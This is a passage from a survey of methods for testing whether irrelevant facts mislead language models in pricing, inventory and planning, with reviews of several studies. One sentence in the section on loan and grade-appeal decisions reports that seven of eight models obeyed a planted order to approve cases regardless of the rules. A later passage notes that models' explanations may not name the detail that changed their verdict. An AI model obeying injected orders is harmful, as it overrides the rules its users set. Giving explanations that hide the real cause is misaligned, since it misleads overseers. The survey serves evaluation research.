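accuracy drop = (number of breaks − number of repairs) / number of pairs

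The numbers of breaks and repairs should appear next to the drop, because 8 breaks with no repairs and 108 breaks with 100 repairs give the same drop. Dividing the breaks by the number of clean problems the model solved also helps, since only those problems can break.

The next measure is regret:

regret = best possible result − result of the model's decision

The tester can express regret in money or as a share of the best result. In the newsvendor problem, a model that orders 270 instead of 225 is off by 20 percent, but it earns 972 on average instead of 1,012.50, a loss of only 4 percent. The share of profit lost in this problem is the square of the relative error in the order, so an order that is 10 percent off loses 1 percent and one that is 2 percent off loses 0.04 percent. Regret therefore suits a business that wants to know what a mistake costs, but a researcher who wants to know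 whether the distractor influenced the model has to look at the decision.

The last measure, pull, gives the direction and size of the move towards the predicted wrong answer:

pull = (answer with distractor − clean answer) / (predicted wrong answer − best decision)

A pull of 0 means that the answer stayed where it was, and a pull of 1 means that it moved by the full distance that the mistake predicts. Suppose the newsvendor is ordering for a day in June and the distractor is that demand is 20 percent higher in December. The best order is 225 and the predicted wrong answer is 270, so the measures disagree in several cases:

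| Clean answer | Answer with distractor | Break or repair | Change in regret | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 270 | Break | +40.50 | 1 |
| 225 | 230 | Break | +0.50 | 0.11 |
| 180 | 216 | Neither | −38.88 | 0.80 |
| 270 | 225 | Repair | −40.50 | −1 |

The model in the third row orders too little, as language models did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, and then raises its order by 20 percent because of December. Accuracy doesn't change because both answers are wrong, and regret falls because the two mistakes nearly cancel, so only the pull shows that the distractor misled the model.

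An average pull of 0.1 could mean that every answer moved a tenth of the distance or that one answer in ten moved the full distance. The tester can tell these apart by reporting the share of answers that match the predicted wrong answer within the rounding tolerance. The same share in the filler version shows how often the model gives that number without the distractor. With repeated runs, the tester should calculate the pull for each run before averaging. If the model orders 225 in half the runs and 270 in the other half, the average is 247.5, an order it did not recommend in any run.

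### A worked analysis of 400 pairs

Suppose a model answers 400 pairs, with 12 breaks and 4 repairs. Its accuracy has fallen by 8 pairs in 400, or 2 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 16 pairs that changed. If the distractor had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to be a break or a repair. The chance of at least 12 breaks in 16 would then be 3.8 percent. Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a p-value of 0.077. The drop isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

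That verdict depends on the version of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact version is too cautious and favour the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. For 12 breaks and 4 repairs, mid-p gives a p-value of 0.049. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes the same problem on a public leaderboard, where a gap of 0.46 points between two models has a p-value of 0.049 under one version and 0.054 under another. The tester should pick a version before seeing the results.

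A confidence interval is more informative than either p-value. With these counts, the interval for the drop runs from about 0 to 4 points. Treating the two accuracies as though they came from separate sets of problems would make the interval more than twice as wide, because it would then include differences in difficulty between problems.

Kotawala also gives the number of pairs needed to detect a drop reliably. If a share D of the pairs changes and accuracy drops by δ, a test at the 0.05 threshold has an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop with

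N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − δ²) / δ²

pairs. Here D is 0.04 and δ is 0.02, which gives about 780 pairs, nearly twice as many as the tester ran. Detecting a drop of 1 point with the same share of changed pairs would take about 3,100. A result that isn't significant at 400 pairs therefore can't support the claim that the distractors had no effect, and *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of correcting biased grading models, gives its readers the same warning about its own 400 pairs.

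To show that a model is steady, the tester has to set a limit in advance, such as a 1-point drop, and check that the whole confidence interval for the drop lies below it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes its tests of this kind from an earlier method by Kaplan, which fixed the limits in advance and included positive controls, cases with a known effect that a sound method should detect. For the mug shop, a positive control could be a prompt telling the model to add the rent per mug to the cost. If the scoring program doesn't then report a pull of about 1, the program is faulty.

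### When nothing breaks

If none of the 400 pairs breaks, the true break rate may still be above zero. A break rate of 0.75 percent would produce no breaks in 400 independent pairs about one time in twenty, so the tester can rule out anything higher with 95 percent confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs. This number includes only pairs whose clean version the model solved, so if it solved 300 of the 400, the limit rises to 1 percent.

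The pairs also have to be independent, and problems from one template usually aren't. If 400 pairs come from 20 templates with 20 sets of numbers each, and a model that handles one set always handles the other 19, the test has only 20 independent cases. Finding no breaks would then rule out only break rates above about 14 percent.

### Resampling by template

The same problem affects the 12 breaks and 4 repairs. The standard remedy is to resample whole templates. A program draws 20 templates at random from the original 20, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy drop on their pairs. It does this several thousand times, and the spread of the results measures how much the drop depends on the choice of templates.

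If the 12 breaks come from 12 different templates and the repairs from 4 others, the standard error of the drop is about 0.9 points. If all 12 breaks come from one template, it is about 3 points, and accuracy doesn't fall in the 36 percent of resamples that omit that template. The result would then show that one kind of problem misleads the model, but not that distractors mislead it in general. Testing more templates would settle the question, while trying more numbers in the existing templates would hardly help.

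Accounting for clustering has changed conclusions. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The exam had too few questions to separate four of the pairs reliably, and the number rose to six after allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject.

Testing several distractor types on several models involves many comparisons, and some will look significant by luck. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, counts the questions that each method "broke" and "fixed" and corrects for 36 comparisons with Holm's method. Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014, the next smallest to be below 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. A distractor that fixed no questions would have to break at least 11 to meet the first threshold.

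### Breaks and ordinary variation

A break can occur without any influence from the distractor. Suppose a model solves each of 400 problems 90 percent of the time, with or without the distractor. With a single run per version, the tester should expect 36 breaks and 36 repairs, so reporting that the distractors "broke 36 answers" would be misleading.

The simplest safeguard is to run the clean version twice and count the breaks and repairs between the two runs. If 4 answers break between the clean runs and 12 break when the distractor is added, the distractor probably caused about 8 of those breaks. This baseline varies by model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* found that 5.37 percent of answers changed between right and wrong in a second run, but the number of changes ranged from none for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 32 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

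Rerunning an identical prompt may still underestimate the baseline variation, because any edit can change a borderline answer. Chen and colleagues also tried four harmless edits, such as adding a generic instruction to use the available tools. Average accuracy barely moved, but some tasks went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. They report that the edits caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns, but this ratio compares the spread of single answers with the spread of an average over 150 tasks. On a common scale, the edits caused about five times as much variation as reruns for the smallest model and about the same amount for the other two. This is still a good reason to compare the distractor with the filler version, not just with a second clean run.

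Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, studied how irrelevant text affects individual answers. They put about 10,000 tokens of invented words (a token is a word or part of one) in front of questions from four question sets. Eight models answered each question 20 times without the text and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different texts. In a distractor test, this text would count as filler because it contains nothing a model could misuse.

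For each question, they calculated the change in the share of correct answers, Δ. The average of Δ over all questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. They added two measures that don't let gains and losses cancel:

instability = average of |Δ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = average drop on the 10 percent of questions that the text harmed most

On MMLU-Pro, the results in percentage points were:

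| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Grok's overall accuracy was almost the same with and without the text, but it fell by 21 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Gains on other questions offset this drop. These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, and they ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to low sharply reduced its instability, although its accuracy on some questions still fell substantially.

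These figures are already corrected for chance variation. Even if the text had no effect, 20 runs with it and 20 runs without it would differ by chance, and taking absolute values or picking out the worst tenth turns those differences into an apparent effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this apparent effect by drawing both groups from the clean runs alone and repeating the calculation 1,000 times. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for 2.2 of the 4.6 points of raw instability and 10.6 of the 20.6 points of raw worst-tail degradation. Without the correction, both results would have been roughly twice as large.

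They also checked the worst tenth by choosing the questions with half of the runs and measuring the drop with the other half. A question chosen through bad luck in the first half is no more likely than usual to be unlucky in the second. This method gave a drop of 12.0 points for GPT-5.5, compared with 10.0 from subtracting chance, and a larger drop in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. Subtracting chance therefore seems to understate the harm slightly.

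In a distractor test, the tester reruns every problem that the model got right in only one version, perhaps 20 times in each version, and uses only the new runs for the estimate. If the model solves a mug problem in 19 of 20 new runs without the rent and in 3 of 20 with it, the tester can safely conclude that adding the rent caused errors. If the counts are 14 and 12, the original difference was probably due to chance.

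The text affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro, the changes on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models, although each model's own changes were fairly consistent between the two halves of its runs. A tester can't assume that problems that are fragile for one model will be fragile for another, so the whole test has to be run on every model.

### Single tries and consistent success

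A shop that asks a model for a price every week needs the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this kind of consistency on easy questions, in 136 groups of four similar ones. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model got a question right c times out of six, the chance that four runs picked from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The formula gives 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. Multiplying the values for the four questions gives the group's score, so a single wrong answer in 24 lowers it from 100 to 33 percent.

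The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single tries right but averaged 85.8 percent on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries (91.2 against 97.8 percent) and by 29.4 points on the strict score (63.0 against 92.4 percent).

Small error rates add up quickly over 16 tries, but less so when the errors fall on the same questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly and independently, it would get all 16 tries right about 70 percent of the time. It actually does so 92.4 percent of the time, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model missed in all six runs and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeated runs help a tester distinguish these cases, which matters because taking the majority of several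 answers can help with an occasional error but not with one that the model makes every time.

Kelly and colleagues' scoring method can be used for pricing and inventory problems, with the four versions of a decision problem as the group. A model that ignores every added fact would score zero, because it gets the twin wrong every time. Their scores don't apply to these problems, because they chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and mistakes in reading images caused 73 percent of the wrong answers.

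A strict score falls as the number of runs or versions grows, as it did with the roughly 40 variants of each problem in the test by Shi and colleagues, so the tester has to state both numbers. The strict score for the clean version alone, over the same number of tries, shows how much of the shortfall would occur without any added facts.

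## What the tests have found in pricing, inventory and planning

Researchers have added extra facts to several kinds of pricing, inventory and planning problems. Few proved that these facts left the best decision unchanged, and few scored the decision itself. A large drop in a model's score therefore doesn't always mean that the extra facts misled it.

### Clean problems

An irrelevant fact can turn a right answer wrong only if the model solves the problem correctly without that fact, so this section starts with results on problems that contain no irrelevant facts. *SabreAgent* (2026), a system for controlling stock, uses language models at the design stage, partly because of the ordering bias that Liu, Chen and Zhong found in the newsvendor problem. The models also read product descriptions and estimate how demand varies over the year. The system always compares the resulting seasonal policy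 with one that has no seasonal adjustment, so a misleading description need not affect the orders.

A model that orders too little can do better with a distractor that raises its order, as with the December remark, because the two mistakes partly cancel. A distractor such as a fixed overhead lowers the order instead. A test of models with this bias therefore needs some distractors that raise the order and some that lower it.

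Planning problems become hard quickly as they grow. In *OPT-Engine*, Chen and colleagues drew ten random problems of each size and counted an answer as right if its best value was within 0.1 percent of the true one. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered either by reasoning in words or by writing code for a solver:

| Problem | Difficulty | Right in words | Right with solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest round trip through a set of cities | Easy | 58.3% | 91.7% |
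| | Hard | 2.0% | 80.0% |
| Most valuable load for a backpack | Easy | 89.2% | 92.3% |
| | Hard | 45.6% | 95.7% |
| Cheapest shipping from warehouses to stores | Easy | 10.0% | 100% |
| | Hard | 0% | 100% |

On the hard round-trip problems, a model reasoning in words gets almost no answers right, so a distractor could hardly lower its score. When the model writes solver code, the remaining errors come mostly from stating the problem wrongly, and a distractor would cause errors at that step too. On IndustryOR, a set of more realistic problems, GPT-5.1 got 54 percent right in words and 65 percent with a solver.

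### Constants and constraints

Chen and colleagues then altered three of the problems. In one experiment they added a constant to the objective, like the mug shop's rent. The driver had to cover 10 extra kilometres whatever the route, the factory paid a fixed operating cost, and the hiker got a bonus for packing at least one item. The bonus isn't strictly constant, because an empty backpack earns nothing, but it doesn't change the best choice when a useful item fits. These additions barely affected accuracy.

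However, the score in this experiment depends on the best value, which the constant changes. One four-city problem has a shortest round trip of 384.8 kilometres. The 10-kilometre detour raises the right answer to 394.8, so a model that ignored it would be 2.5 percent too low and fail. A model that added 10 kilometres to each of the four legs would still pick the best route, because every route has four legs, but its total of 424.8 would also fail.

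The correct totals do suggest that the models found the right routes. But the models had to use the added number to score, whereas the mug shop's owner needs a model that ignores the rent when setting the price. The wording also made the task easier, because Chen and colleagues wrote that the factory pays its fixed cost "regardless of decisions". Yang, Li and colleagues ban such open hints from their distractors.

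In another experiment, Chen and colleagues added real constraints, such as a closed road between two cities, a requirement that the hiker take exactly one of two items, or a limit on how much the factory can order on a certain day. Accuracy fell substantially on all three problems, whether the models worked in words or with solver code, and the models sometimes left a constraint out of their work.

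Chen and colleagues didn't separate the constraints that change the best plan from those that don't. An order limit, for example, matters only if it is low enough to change the plan. Scoring by value partly makes up for this, because a model that leaves out a constraint that makes no difference still reports the right value. The omissions that lowered accuracy must therefore have involved constraints that mattered, so this result is closer to over-filtering than to distraction.

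Wording alone doesn't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues wrote the round-trip problem in three styles, from "shortest possible route" to "shortest Hamiltonian tour", with the same numbers. Accuracy stayed stable as the language grew more technical. This comparison only partly replaces a test with neutral filler, because it varies the vocabulary but not the length.

### Extra columns in a data table

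Tables of business data usually have more columns than a decision needs. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *NLData2Opt*, gave models a problem description without numbers and a separate set of tables, and asked them to formulate the problem in a language a solver can read. In some versions, the tables include columns that the problem doesn't use. A formulation scores 1 if its best value matches the true one and 0.7 if the value is 30 percent off. Code that doesn't run scores 0.

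Ten models took the test on about 170 problems from three sets. These are the scores of five of them without and with the extra columns, when the tables gave every needed number directly:

| Model | Textbook problems | Easier problems | Complex problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.699 → 0.655 | 0.762 → 0.586 | 0.853 → 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.290 → 0.223 | 0.553 → 0.284 | 0.794 → 0.678 |
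| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.733 → 0.613 | 0.753 → 0.697 | 0.630 → 0.551 |
| GPT-4o | 0.150 → 0.627 | 0.639 → 0.513 | 0.612 → 0.385 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 → 0.273 | 0 → 0.219 | 0 → 0.032 |

All three Claude models scored lower with the extra columns on every set, as they would if the columns distracted them. The rest of the table is harder to believe. Irrelevant columns can't have made GPT-4o better at solving textbook problems, so its rise from 0.150 to 0.627 probably means that its code often failed to run in the version without them. Gemini's zeros look like the same fault.

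Across all models and methods, only 45 percent of the formulations ran when the data lacked the extra columns, and 48 percent ran when it had them. The share with exactly the right value rose from 22 to 25 percent. In the three harder versions of the test, where models first had to calculate or forecast some of the numbers, this share rose from 8 to 10 percent, 7 to 12 percent and 8 to 11 percent. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues conclude that similar but irrelevant data hinders models. Their results support this for the Claude models, but the other models' failures to write working code obscure the effect.

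In the researchers' first experiments, the extra columns made no significant difference. Scores fell only after they added columns closer in meaning to the ones the problem needs. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in school arithmetic. But similar columns are also more likely to make a question unfair. If a table lists both a "unit cost" and a "landed cost" and the description asks for the lowest cost, a model that uses the landed cost may have read the question sensibly.

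Liu, Atarashi and colleagues kept the original problem's best value as the right answer and counted an altered version as valid only if that value stayed the same. Their test therefore covers unused data but not facts such as rent, which change the profit without changing the decision. They used language models to review the altered versions and acknowledge that automated checks can't catch every error.

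### Added wishes

Some added text describes what people in the story want. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, worked with constraint programming, in which a user states the rules of a problem and a solver looks for an arrangement that satisfies them. They took ten problems from a standard library and added Sudoku. First they moved each problem into a new setting, for example by turning Sudoku into a puzzle about chess queens in different garments. Then they kept the new setting and added distracting text. Each model had one attempt per version, at temperature zero, and the researchers judged by hand whether it had stated the right problem:

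| Model | Original (of 11) | New setting | New setting and distracting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The new setting lowers the score by itself, so the effect of the distracting text is the difference between the last two columns. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each solved three fewer problems with the distracting text. Even if no answer improved, a loss of three has a p-value of 0.25 in McNemar's test, so only Claude 4's loss of six is large enough to suggest more than chance.

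Much of the distracting text was not irrelevant. Pellegrino and Mauro say that they cannot guarantee that every rewritten problem is equivalent to its original, and the individual problems bear this out:

| Rewritten problem | Added text | Does it change the task? | Models that acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones delivering to zones | Workloads should be balanced | No. Every valid timetable gives each drone the same set of time steps | None |
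| Ordering DNA samples | Avoid large jumps between neighbours | No. Every valid order contains the same eleven jumps | None |
| Placing signal beacons | Beacons differ in range and cost | Probably not, if all of them must be placed | Claude 4, GPT-4 |
| Arranging panels on templates | Some arrangements may not be feasible | Unclear, because the text doesn't identify them | Claude 4, GPT-4 |
| Scheduling research teams | Teams should be as interdisciplinary as possible | Yes, it gives a reason to prefer some valid schedules | All three |

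A short proof shows that the wishes in the first two rows can't affect the answer. In the delivery problem, each drone must use every time step exactly once, so the workloads are balanced in any solution. In the DNA problem, twelve samples have eleven pairs of neighbours, and all eleven possible jumps must appear, so no order can avoid the large ones. All three models ignored both wishes. Pellegrino and Mauro attribute this to the explicit mathematical rules in these two problems, which may well be right, but these are also the two problems where ignoring the wish is clearly correct.

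Many schedules for the research teams tie for best, so a coordinator's wish for mixed teams is a sensible way to choose among them. A model that includes this wish in its formulation makes a mistake only if doing so shortens the schedule or breaks a rule.

The scoring may also have counted some good decisions as errors. One problem is to divide a park into square areas that fill it completely, and the added text says the planners would like to minimise the unused space. All three models turned the task into a minimisation, and Pellegrino and Mauro marked them wrong. But the smallest possible unused space is zero, and a layout that reaches zero while keeping the other rules solves the original problem. Solving the models' formulations and checking the layouts would have shown whether the change of form led to wrong answers.

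### One sentence about weak demand

Lee and Park simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1.00 each to make, and a language model sets each firm's price over 300 rounds. They added one sentence to one firm's prompt under the label "Market signal:". It read, "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." The simulated demand did not change.

They measured the outcome with an index of the two firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds. It is 0 at the Nash equilibrium, where both firms charge about 1.47, and 1 at a price of about 1.92, which gives the firms the highest joint profit. The index can be turned back into a profit, and the profit into the price that would produce it if both firms charged the same amount, no higher than 1.92:

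| Model | Index without → with the sentence | Profit per firm and round | Matching price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.61 → −1.88 | 0.293 → 0.008 | 1.66 → 1.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.59 → −1.95 | 0.291 → 0 | 1.65 → 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 → −0.41 | 0.305 → 0.176 | 1.70 → 1.37 |

One sentence eliminated nearly all the profit in GPT-4o's market and over 40 percent of it in Claude Haiku 4.5's. Among nine open models, the effect ranged from almost nothing for Gemma 27B to a fall of 3.69 in the index for Gemma 9B. An index below about −1.95 means that the firms lose money on average, so Gemma 9B, at −3.84, was selling far below cost. Larger models were not consistently less affected. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, the effect was 0.72 for the smallest, 1.39 for the next size and 0.35 for the largest.

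Whether the sentence is irrelevant depends on the rest of the prompt. Lee and Park supplied the demand formula and all its parameters, so the sentence adds nothing if the model takes them as correct. They describe this part of the prompt in their appendix but don't quote it. The parts they do quote include no statement that demand will stay fixed for 300 rounds, so a model could reasonably have treated the sentence as evidence that the parameters were out of date.

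That reading excuses a lower price but not a price of 1.02. In Lee and Park's market, the price p that earns a firm the most in a single round satisfies

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − q)

where 1 is the unit cost, 0.25 measures how strongly customers distinguish between the products, and q is the firm's share of customers. Since q lies between 0 and 1, the best price is always above 1.25, however weak demand is and whatever the rival charges. If the parameter for product quality fell from 2.0 to 1.8 and both firms knew it, the equilibrium price would drop only from 1.47 to 1.45. GPT-4o's reaction is therefore a mistake even if the sentence is true. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a less clear case. A price of 1.37 would be the best reply to a rival that charged about 1.20, so a model that expected a price war could defend it.

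When the added text instead read "Market conditions are stabilizing with steady demand", GPT-4o mini's index fell to −1.89, almost as far as with the bad news. GPT-4o's index went to +0.22 and Claude Haiku 4.5's to +0.67, both close to where they started. Steady demand is no reason to give up profit, so GPT-4o mini's drop further weakens the explanation that it was updating its estimate of demand.

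Lee and Park also changed only the format of the rival's price, for example by writing 1.47 out in words, which clearly has no bearing on the decision. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly reacted. GPT-4o mini's index dropped from +0.59 to −0.24, but its five runs varied so widely that the drop could be due to chance.

As a control for added text, they put neutral sentences in the same place, such as one saying that firms set prices over a series of rounds. They tested three of these sentences on each of three small open models, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. Pooling the three sentences showed an effect on Llama 8B, whose index fell by 0.74, but the sentence about weak demand lowered it by more than five times as much. They did not try neutral sentences on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The baselines also differed between sets of runs. Without any added text, Llama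 8B scored −1.19 in the main experiment and +0.79 in the control experiment. Each comparison uses its own baseline, but this shift of about 2 points is as large as many of the effects.

The index is also a weak measure of distraction because it combines both firms' decisions. If the firm that read the sentence charged 1.00, the other firm's best reply would be about 1.32, and the index would be about −1.65. GPT-4o's index of −1.88 is lower, so either the first firm sold below cost or the second cut its price too far in response. In the nine open models, the second firm's price moved by 83 to 99 percent as much as the first firm's. Some of the lost profit therefore comes from copying a bad price, which is a different mistake from believing the sentence. A simpler experiment would show one model both firms' past prices, ask it for a single price, and compare that price with the best reply,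 with and without the sentence.

### Facts that a planner has to ask for

In the test by Tang and colleagues, an agent must ask a simulated person for missing facts. A solver labels each fact as relevant or not, and the score depends on the agent's plan. Four frontier models uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that change the best plan and 32 to 41 percent of similar facts that don't. The gap for each model was between 5 and 11 percentage points, so the models asked only slightly more often about the facts that mattered.

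This result is about the questions agents ask, and a low gap is less damning than it seems. In the ride task, an agent that asks when vehicle 2 must return doesn't know yet that the answer is a harmless 10:40. A return by 9:00 might have changed the plan, so the question can be sensible even if its answer turns out not to matter. Asking about a look-alike uses up a question, whereas misusing a distractor gives a worse plan.

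Another condition in the same study comes closer to a test of distraction. Tang and colleagues also gave each model a full brief, with every hidden fact in the first message. The message therefore contained the look-alikes along with the facts that matter. The results were far better than when the models had to ask:

| Measure of the first plan | Model has to ask | Full brief |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans that could not be carried out, across the four models | 58–98% | 5–28% |
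| Average loss of the best model (0 is a perfect plan, 1 a useless one) | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The best model produced nearly optimal plans even though its instructions contained several proven distractors, which is good evidence that a strong model can plan well in their presence. The test doesn't measure the distractors' effect, because there is no version of the full instructions without them. A weaker model's plans failed on 28 percent of tasks, and it may have been misled by a distractor, ignored a fact that mattered or simply built a bad schedule.

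Running the models again with the look-alikes removed from the brief would settle this with little extra work, since the solver has already labelled every fact. None of the tests described so far does the equivalent for prices or stock. Such a test would add a supply limit that doesn't affect the decision, a rival's unchanged price or an off-season remark, and then check the price or order the model chooses.

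Results also depended on whether a person or a simulated user answered the model's questions. In 79 sessions with 19 human participants, people who had rejected a plan left out the fact that would correct it in 43 percent of their replies, compared with 7 percent for an ordinary simulated user. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner on 22 tasks, 32.9 percent of first plans could not be carried out when people answered its questions, and 48.5 percent when the ordinary simulated user did. With a full brief, the figures were 6.3 and 3.0 percent, so most of the difficulty came from having to ask for information, and it was greater with the simulated user.

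### Emotional stories and fixed rules

Where a written rule determines the decision, models have resisted irrelevant text well. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, tested nine decisions about loans, grade appeals and emergency care. In one of them, refinancing a mortgage requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right decision is to refuse. The researchers prepared three versions:

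- One adds the applicant's vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger.
- Another adds a passage of about the same length on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden.
- The last one raises the credit score to 700, so the right decision is to approve.

These match the distractor, the neutral filler and the relevant twin. Under the rule, the story is irrelevant because hardship doesn't change a credit score. Both researchers checked the right answer to every case.

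Eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, answered each version 20 times. The rate of favourable decisions was 0.1 percentage points lower with the emotional story than with the neutral passage (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.4). Individual decisions changed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, or 2.9 percent. Of these changes, 45 percent favoured the applicant and 55 percent went against, a split that ordinary variation between runs would also produce. Stronger emotion made no difference either. The most intense stories changed the rate by −0.6 points and the moderate ones by +0.6.

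Chun and Elkins had told the models that such stories were inadmissible, which could explain the result. When they removed this instruction, the effect stayed negligible. In a separate check, they put the story inside the case file as a statement by the applicant. Favourable decisions rose by 2.3 points, which was within the range of chance. The models' decisions could still be changed, since seven of the eight obeyed a planted order to approve the case regardless of the rules.

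When the evidence was changed, models gave the new right answer in 82.2 percent of runs, but in two of the academic cases they did so in only 44.1 and 55.3 percent. If a model overlooks new evidence in a grade appeal, the fact that it also ignores a sad story in the same appeal is weak evidence that it can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The financial and medical cases give stronger evidence, because the models nearly always responded to the relevant facts there.

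Mistral 7B was the one exception to the pattern. It became 2.6 points less favourable with the story, and its interval excluded zero. But 24.6 percent of its replies to the neutral passages were missing or unusable, compared with 17.8 percent for the stories. Chun and Elkins calculate that this imbalance alone could account for the shift.

The sample of nine cases is also small. If nine independent cases show no effect, it is still possible, at 95 percent confidence, that up to about 28 percent of such cases would show one, and having the models answer each case more times does not lower that figure. A further set of five immigration cases showed a shift of 0.8 points towards approval, which was statistically detectable but within the 3-point limit that Chun and Elkins had set in advance.

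A yes-or-no decision can also hide a weak influence, as it did in the sunk-cost question. The applicant at 672 is 8 points short, so a model that treated the hardship as worth 5 points without saying so would still refuse. The hardship stories also offer no number to put in a formula and don't concern the credit score itself, whereas Lee and Park's sentence was about demand, which a good price depends on. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can apply an explicit threshold despite an emotional appeal and still cut its price sharply in response to a remark about the market.

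No such rule exists for many everyday choices. Chun and Elkins cite other research in which models judged the same text differently when its source was named. Choices between products are even harder to score. If a shopper asking a model for a jacket recommendation mentions a recent hiking trip, the trip may indicate what the shopper needs, and a different recommendation could be better. The trip counts as a distractor only if the tester has fixed the shopper's preferences in advance, as the demand formula does for the price of a mug.

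## Why answers move and what makes models steadier

When a distractor makes a model's answer wrong, the tester has to work out which mistake the model made, because different mistakes need different remedies. The quickest check is to compare the wrong answer with the one each mistake would produce. For example, spreading the rent over the mugs would give 32.50, and treating the supply limit of 60 as a target would give 20.

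Two other mistakes are harder to spot. A model's answer may move towards a number only because the text mentions it, which psychologists call anchoring when people do it. The model may also solve a different problem from the one stated, for example by undercutting a rival's price when the demand formula gives it no reason to.

One answer can fit several mistakes. If a rival charges 26, a price of 25 may come from undercutting the rival, but a model that forgets the cost of the mugs also answers 25. If the model answered 30 on the clean version, forgetting the cost is the less likely explanation. To separate the others, the tester changes the number in the distractor and asks again, because each mistake moves the answer differently:

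| Distractor | Mistake | Price with the first number | Price with the second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent of 200, then 24 | Spreads the rent over 40 mugs | 32.50 | 30.30 |
| | Drifts a tenth of the way to the figure | 47 | 29.40 |
| Supply limit of 60, then 70 | Treats the limit as a target | 20 | 15 |
| | Drifts a tenth of the way to the figure | 33 | 34 |
| Rival's price of 26, then 34 | Matches the rival | 26 | 34 |
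| | Undercuts the rival by 1 | 25 | 33 |
| | Drifts a tenth of the way to the figure | 29.60 | 30.40 |
| | Adds the rival's price to demand (100 − 2p + 26) | 36.50 | 38.50 |

A rent of 200 raises the price whether the model anchors on the rent or spreads it. A rent of 24 distinguishes the two mistakes, because anchoring on it lowers the price while spreading it still raises the price. When the rival's price changes, a model that matches or undercuts it changes its own price by the same amount, and a model that anchors on it changes its price by less. If the answer changes but doesn't vary with the number at all, the cause is more likely to be ordinary variation between runs or the extra length of the text than the fact itself.

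### Asking for the facts and computing the answer in code

The tester can also ask the model to list the facts it used. A list can reveal a missing fact as well as an extra one, such as the two months that a bar lasts in Shi and colleagues' soap problem.

If a model's list of the facts it used leaves out the irrelevant detail, that is weak evidence that the model ignored it, because a model's account of its reasoning can differ from what produced the answer. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models pairs of short cases, such as loan applications, that differed only in a detail meant to be irrelevant, such as a name or the source of a report. The decision changed in 140 pairs. In 20 percent of those, a program that compares meanings rated the model's two explanations as equivalent, so a list of facts would probably have looked normal. In the other 80 percent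 the explanations differed, but they may not have named the detail that caused the change.

A firmer check splits the task in two. The model fills in a form with the unit cost, the demand formula, any limits and the goal, and a program computes the best price from the form. The tester then compares the program's price with the price the model gives on its own:

- If the form has a unit cost of 15 and both prices are 32.50, the model folded in the rent while it was reading the problem.
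- If the form has a unit cost of 10 and only the model's own price is 32.50, it read the problem correctly and went wrong later.
- If the form is correct and the model's own price is 25 beside a rival at 26, the model set the formula aside and priced by a rule about competition.

The form has to record whether a limit is "at most 60" or "exactly 60", because the program returns 30 for the first and 20 for the second. Filling in a form may also prevent the mistake the tester wants to study, so the model's own price should come from a separate conversation.

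### What happens inside the network

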